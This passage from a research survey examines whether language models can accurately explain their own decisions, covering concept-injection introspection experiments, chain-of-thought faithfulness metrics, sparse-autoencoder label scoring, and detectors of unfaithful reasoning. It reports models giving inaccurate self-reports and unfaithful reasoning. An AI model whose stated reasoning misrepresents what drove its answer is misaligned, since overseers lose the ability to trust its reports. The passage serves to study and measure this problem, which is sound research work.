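Someone can also ask a model directly what would have changed its answer. A doctor, for example, might ask what blood pressure would have moved a patient from high risk to low. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models such questions. They chose tasks with few enough possible inputs that they could run every one and find the smallest change that would alter each answer. In the simplest task, the model judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, which had only 1,920 possible combinations.

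When the models were asked for any change that would alter their answer, their suggestions worked 97% of the time on the income task, but the changes were usually far larger than necessary. When asked what would make it value a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 named the largest house in the dataset (four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases. This is true but barely informative, because anyone would expect a model to give that house a high price.

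When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the model's answer, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%, because most of the suggested changes were too small. Unstable answers were not the main reason, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic was not the main reason either, since o3 could compare the sizes of changes perfectly.

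DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning hints at the cause. In the 30 examples that Mayne and colleagues read, the model never tried to predict its own answer and often discussed the decision as if another model had made it. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. So a model can give a safe answer that any observer could have given, or a precise one that is usually wrong.

### Injected concepts

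Researchers can create a fact about a model that does not appear in the transcript at all. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at Anthropic by concept injection. To find the pattern for a concept such as dust, he recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern *v* to the activations *h* during an unrelated conversation, at a strength *α*:

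$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a version of the prompt in which the researcher explains that half of the trials are controls. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. It raised no false alarms in 100 control trials.

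A correct report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, while a denial is weak evidence that there was none. In one failed trial, the injected concept was the ocean, and Opus wrote that it detected nothing and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only the detection and the name of the concept. Claude might have invented its remarks about how the thought felt.

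Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The transcript was the same up to Claude's answer, so an observer who read only that would have had no reason to judge the two cases differently.

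These results count against the outside-observer explanation more firmly than any of the tests on ordinary behaviour, but simpler mechanisms could still explain them. An injection might just make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions, although other researchers have found one in different models. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues examined how much self-knowledge a correct report requires. They altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one, so guessing would be right 11% of the time.

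| OLMo 3 32B | Simple classifier reading the activations | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier could find the sentence well above chance even in a network with random weights. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, and the model may learn to detect it without being able to inspect anything else about itself. The finished model's accuracy also depended on where the researchers made the injection, and was only 37.7% at a slightly later layer. Rubin and colleagues conclude only that finding an injection is weak evidence that a model could explain its reasoning, not that introspection is absent.

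### Useful reports without privileged access

A self-report can be useful even if an outsider could have written it. A nurse who asks why a model flagged a patient benefits from learning that age was decisive, whichever model supplies the explanation. The model that made the decision is often the easiest one to ask, and its report may include a detail from a long transcript that a hurried reader would miss. A report that relies on privileged access can also be useless. For example, nobody needs a model to predict the second character of its own answer, because they can run the model and read the answer.

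Privileged access would matter most when the cause of a behaviour is missing from the transcript and is hard to test by editing the prompt, because an observer would then have little information. For example, the model may have suspected it was being tested. Most of the evidence concerns easier cases.

| Study | What the model reports | Outsider | Model's score | Outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
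| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Trained on the model | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or challenge changes its answer | Trained on the model | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint | Trained on the model | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of varied edits | Trained on the model | About equal | About equal |
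| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Its reasons for a decision | Not trained on the model | 30–36% NSG | 28–33% NSG |

The sharpest conflict is between Li and Karvonen, because both compared Qwen3-8B with a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The length of the behaviour could explain it, since Li's models had to predict a single letter, which a model might be able to simulate internally, whereas most of Karvonen's claims concern long responses. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the variety of their edits may matter instead, because both models first have to learn how the target generally behaves, and any private information might help only after that, with more training data than they used. They also think the effect may be fragile, and Binder's failure to find it with hints supports that.

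Experiments could separate these possibilities. Researchers could repeat Li's test with the same questions and hints, but have Qwen3-8B write a paragraph before answering. If its advantage disappeared, self-simulation would be the better explanation. If the advantage persisted and also emerged in Karvonen's test as the training data grew, variety would be the more likely obstacle. A third experiment could use a model closely related to the target as the outsider, as Li and colleagues did for feature descriptions. If that model predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, the advantage would come from resembling the target, and an auditor could get the same information without asking the target about itself.

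## Whether the scores can tell good explanations from bad

Running an edited prompt shows whether an explanation was right about that edit, but not whether it is faithful to the process that produced the original answer. Researchers have therefore devised scores for faithfulness, and others for how well a label fits a feature. These scores help people choose between explanations only if they discriminate, meaning that they rank good explanations above bad ones. To test that, researchers need explanations whose quality they already know.

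### Pairs with a known order

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced the term diagnosticity for this property of a score. Suppose researchers have two explanations of the same output, *u* and *v*, and know that *u* is more faithful. The diagnosticity of a score *F* is the probability that it ranks them correctly:

$$D(F) = P\big(F(u) > F(v) \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v\big)$$

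The paper compared attributions with random numbers, which any reasonable attribution method should beat. Some pairs may be mislabelled, but if each pair has a chance of less than *ε* of being the wrong way round, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than *ε*. Even so, the scores for attributions have not done well. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports average diagnosticities between 0.349 and 0.529 for four scores.

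Testing a score on explanations in words requires a plausible wrong explanation for comparison, since nobody would mistake random text for an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made such pairs by editing what models treat as fact. In one example, they edited one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, and the reverse is true of the explanation that she is a lawyer. A score passes if it is higher for the researcher explanation than for the lawyer explanation when both are given for the first copy's answer.

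The two explanations have the same form and support the same answer, so a score that rewards only fluency or correctness can't tell them apart. The benchmark also includes analogies, multi-step questions and counting. In one counting example, a model normally says that two of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. A copy of the model edited to treat the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture also says two.

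### Damaging the reasoning

Most of the scores that Zaman and Srivastava tested come from Lanham and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that researchers damage a model's chain of thought and see whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model presumably did not depend on that reasoning.

| Test | Change to the reasoning | Sign of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
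| Early answering | Cut it off partway | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with dots | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Insert an error | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword it | The answer stays the same |

These tests originally gave a yes or no. Zaman and Srivastava also tried a graded version, which for the first three tests is

$$F = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{damaged reasoning})$$

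and for paraphrasing is 1 minus this difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first copy gives "no" a probability of 98% after the explanation about the researcher, 93% after the one about the lawyer, and 70% after dots. The graded scores are 0.28 and 0.23, so the faithful explanation wins. The yes/no test can't separate the two, because the answer is "no" in every case.

### How two versions of one study disagree

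Zaman and Srivastava first posted their study in February 2025 and published a revision in November. The table shows diagnosticity on the fact-checking task for the models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Score | First version, Qwen / Gemma | Published version, Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.828 / 0.893 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.756 / 0.838 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.534 / 0.427 |
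| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.556 / 0.525 |
| Uplift for a simulator | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.501 / 0.507 |

The first and published versions favour different scores. In the first version, from March 2025, paraphrasing was the most reliable score. It was significantly above 0.5 in five of eight measurements (four tasks, each with two models), and no score beat 0.5 in all eight. In the published version, from December, filler tokens beat 0.5 in all eight, while paraphrasing did so in only four.

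One reason is how the two versions treat ties. The first version counted a tie as a failure, which hardly affects graded scores but ruins yes/no ones. Suppose a yes/no score approves explanations at random, each with probability *q*. The chance that it approves the faithful explanation and rejects the other is *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 0.25. So 0.5 was not the chance level for these scores, and a result near zero did not mean that they preferred unfaithful explanations. The published version gives half credit for ties:

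$$D = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{pairs}}$$

With this formula, any random score averages 0.5. On fact-checking with Qwen, the yes/no form of the filler-token test rose from 0.008 to 0.500, as expected if about 98% of the pairs were ties. This result is at chance, so the test still doesn't help identify which explanation is faithful.

Ties can't explain the change for Gemma. Even if every pair that the filler-token score failed to rank correctly had been a tie, half credit would have raised 0.280 only to 0.64, not to 0.893. A footnote in the published version suggests another reason, which is that the results depend heavily on whether the score uses the signed change in probability or only its size. If Gemma becomes more confident in its answer when dots replace an explanation, a score that uses only the size would treat this as evidence that Gemma relied on the explanation,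 while a signed score would treat it as evidence against.

Uplift did poorly largely because the simulator had to predict the answer to the original question, and both explanations imply "no". A follow-up such as "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" would distinguish them, because the explanation about the researcher implies "no" and the other implies "yes". So this result doesn't count against measuring uplift on counterfactual inputs.

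### When the edits fail

A pair of explanations has a known order only if the edit to the model worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the edited model found the faithful explanation more probable than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but it did so less than half the time for analogies, probably because those edits contradicted famous facts, such as which city is the capital of France. They therefore call their main results on analogies unreliable. These include the highest figure in the main experiments, 0.939, for a score that compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

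The success of filler tokens also depends on how the researchers made the pairs. In the main experiments, they put the new fact in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves so that each would mention it. When they changed Qwen's weights instead, diagnosticity on fact-checking fell from 0.828 to 0.498, but many of those edits had failed. When they kept the fact in the prompt and let Qwen write the explanations, it fell to 0.485. Across all the scores, they found no significant difference between the two sources of explanations, but for filler tokens on fact-checking, using model-written explanations reduced a strong result to about chance level. This drop matters because people usually need to grade explanations that models wrote.

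It is also unclear what the filler-token score measures in these pairs. In one variant, the researchers replaced each explanation with the same three filler tokens, and diagnosticity improved on most tasks. This makes the damaged prompts identical, so the second term of the formula cancels out when the two explanations are compared. The ranking then depends only on which explanation leaves the model more confident in its answer. Since the prompt contains the new fact, that may just be the explanation that repeats it. The score could therefore be measuring agreement with the prompt rather than reliance on the reasoning.

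Other researchers already rely on these rankings. *CASE* (2026), which tries to make chains of thought more faithful, uses filler tokens and early answering as its main corruption tests because Zaman and Srivastava found them among the most reliable. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses all four tests in their yes/no form, though it calls that form coarse and notes that, without ground truth, every such score is only a proxy.

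### Labels that differ in one respect

Researchers can test label scores in the same way, by comparing a correct label with a specific wrong one. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests described earlier change which inputs fit a label. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, instead changed how strongly the feature should respond to those inputs. For each of 80 synthetic features, they wrote a correct label and a wrong one that swapped the inputs causing high and medium activity. Under both labels, the feature is active on the same inputs.

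| Way of scoring | Features for which the correct label won |
|---|---|
| Rank three texts by expected activity | 80 of 80 |
| Predict activity on a fixed scale | 67 of 80 |
| Yes/no questions, including fuzzing | At most 22 of 80 |

Yes/no questions do badly here because both labels imply the same answers. As with the yes/no corruption tests, when the correct label doesn't come first, the two labels may often be tied, rather than the wrong one scoring higher. The comparison also favours the ranking method, which Zhang and Wang designed to detect differences in strength. The comparison would be less relevant to someone who only needs to know whether a feature will be active.

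### Scoring labels without reading them

A label can also get a high score because the test is easy to pass without it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), Chen looked for explanation-free baselines, which are rules for answering the same test questions as the scorer without using the label. The main data were 1,001 runs of the fuzzing test that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In this test, a language model uses a label to judge whether the marks in a passage are on the right tokens.

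The passages that activated the feature were 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia had cut them so that the strongest activation was usually on the ninth token. That token almost always had a mark. In the other passages, a program had placed the marks at fixed positions that almost never included the ninth token. The rule "say yes if the ninth token has a mark" therefore achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the labels, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which read them.

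The number of marks also revealed which passages were activating. Activating passages averaged 1.9 marks and the others 3.6, and a rule that used only this count scored 0.969. Newer runs for Gemma 2 used a different passage length, 127 tokens, and the strongest activation could be anywhere in the passage, so the rule about the central token scored only 0.552. But the rule that counted marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models.

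Chen also proved how well any such rule can do. Let *P*<sub>+</sub> be the distribution of mark patterns on activating passages and *P*<sub>−</sub> the distribution on the others. A rule that says yes to a set of patterns *A* has a balanced accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_+(A) + 1 - P_-(A)\big) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest possible difference between *P*<sub>+</sub>(*A*) and *P*<sub>−</sub>(*A*) for any set *A*. If the two distributions have nothing in common, TV is 1 and a rule can be perfect. If they are identical, TV is 0 and every rule that sees only the marks scores exactly 0.5. This suggests a remedy, which is to copy the marks for each inactive passage from a randomly chosen activating one. Chen has not yet built such a test.

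The figure of 0.979 is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the program had instead placed the marks on inactive passages at random, the rule about the ninth token would score 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. This doesn't affect the rule that counts marks, since that rule doesn't depend on their positions.

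The scorers did not necessarily use a cue just because it was in the data. For each of three language models, Chen found 16 items in which the central mark pointed to the wrong answer, and the models rarely chose that answer. The models did tend to be more accurate on features where counting marks worked well, so they may have used the number of marks as a cue.

Chen also did not show that the cues change which labels score highest. A commercial model called Jev predicted the activity of 49 features from their labels, first on Neuronpedia's passages and then on passages cut at random points, where a token's position gave no clue to the feature's activity. The average correlation with the real activity fell from 0.478 to 0.331, although the passages also differed in length and in how many activated the feature. The features ranked similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.732.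 With only one scorer and a small sample, a smaller reordering could have gone unnoticed. The evidence so far counts against treating 0.838 as a measure of label quality, but not against treating a label that scores 0.9 as probably better than one that scores 0.6.

Jev used the labels on the passages cut at random. When Chen shuffled the labels so that each feature got another feature's label, Jev's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. The result for Neuronpedia's passages was less reassuring, because a small model that Chen trained on them without any labels achieved 83% of the score of the same model trained with labels.

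### Good labels for untrained networks

A high score may be weak evidence of what the network has learned, even if the scorer reads the label and the label is right. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes, with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features of the trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as accurately.

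The scores may still measure the labels' accuracy correctly. As with the randomised copies of BERT, information about individual words can survive random layers, so a feature could respond only to the word "Tuesday" and be accurately labelled "the word Tuesday". But a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts the model learned in training and uses to produce its answers. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this problem, because the "Tuesday" label fits its feature better than another feature's label would. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same procedure on randomised networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

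### Unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers

Edited models provide pairs of explanations in which one is known to be better than the other, but the cases are artificial. The alternative is to have people judge real chains of thought. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) collected more than 1,000 of these from four models, labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful, and used them to test eleven methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning.

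Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked what such detectors were picking up. They measured each detector by the probability that it rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, counting ties as half. Zaman and Srivastava use the same formula, but here the two chains usually answer different questions, and one answer may be right and the other wrong. These differences matter because of how the labels are distributed.

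| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

About 69% of the unfaithful chains ended in a wrong answer, compared with 29% of the faithful ones. A rule that flags every chain with a wrong answer therefore scores ½(1 + 0.69 − 0.29), or about 0.70, without using the reasoning. An auditor usually cannot apply this rule, because it requires knowing the correct answer, but it is a good baseline. The next table compares it with other detectors on the 633 chains for which Angdembay and colleagues had every measurement.

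| Detector | All chains | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Language-model judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

None of the formula-based detectors clearly beat the rule about wrong answers. The number of reasoning steps scored 0.575, and a test of whether each step followed from the earlier ones scored 0.569. Only the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did better, scoring 0.782 across all the labelled chains. It did much worse on wrong answers, which contain most of the unfaithful reasoning. None of the formulas did detectably better than guessing on those answers.

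The step-removal score deletes one step at a time and averages how much the probability of the final answer changes. On these chains, a large change more often indicated unfaithful reasoning, the opposite of how the score is meant to be read. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model justifying an answer it could not have reached alone depends more on the text. They found the same reversal in chains influenced by a hint, but the faithful chains in that test all came from problems the model could solve without the hint, so this result supports their explanation more than it provides independent evidence of the reversal.

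This seems to conflict with Zaman and Srivastava's finding that filler tokens work best, since both scores are computed by removing reasoning. But each of their pairs has the same question, answer and model, so how easily the model can answer without the reasoning has little effect on the ranking, whereas it can largely determine the ranking when the chains come from different questions. A score might therefore help a developer choose between two explanations of one answer and still be useless to an auditor deciding which explanations to distrust across a thousand answers.

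The labelling may partly explain the link between wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning. The people who judged the chains may have seen whether the answers were correct, and a wrong answer could have made the reasoning look worse. The benchmark's documentation also reversed the codes for correct and wrong answers until its maintainers fixed the error in July 2026. Angdembay and colleagues had worked out the right codes from the data, but anyone who trusted the documentation would have swapped the middle and right-hand columns of a table like the one above.

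### Reporting baselines beside the score

These failures have different causes, but a comparison that costs little to run would have exposed each of them.

| Baseline | Example | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that never reads the explanation | Say yes if the ninth token has a mark | The test items give away the answer |
| Explanations shuffled between cases | Give each feature another feature's label | The scorer does as well with any explanation |
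| A randomised network | Label the features of an untrained model | The score does not depend on what the model learned |
| Something that tends to accompany bad explanations | Suspect every wrong answer | The detector finds that instead |

Chen proposes reporting each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanations, tested on the same items. A score would count as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the rule's score and if shuffling the explanations lowers it to the rule's level or below. The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition, at 0.838 against the rule's 0.979. Jev's score on the passages cut at random meets both conditions. It is higher than the 0.015 scored by the best position-based rule, chosen with hindsight, and it falls to 0.013 when the labels are shuffled.

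The first two baselines are useful together because each can miss what the other finds. An explanation-free rule shows that a cue is available, but not that the scorer used it, and someone has to think of the cue first. Shuffling the explanations works even if nobody has identified the cue. The items stay the same, so a scorer that relies on how they were constructed will keep its high score.

Beating a shuffled label is a low standard, however, because a label taken from another feature is usually wrong in every respect. For a feature that is active on "stop" in "don't stop", the label "stop" could easily score higher than "film titles" and still score as high as "stop after a negative". To test whether a score can separate those last two, researchers need pairs that differ only in the relevant respect, like Zhang and Wang's labels or the explanations that call Rihanna a researcher and a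 lawyer.
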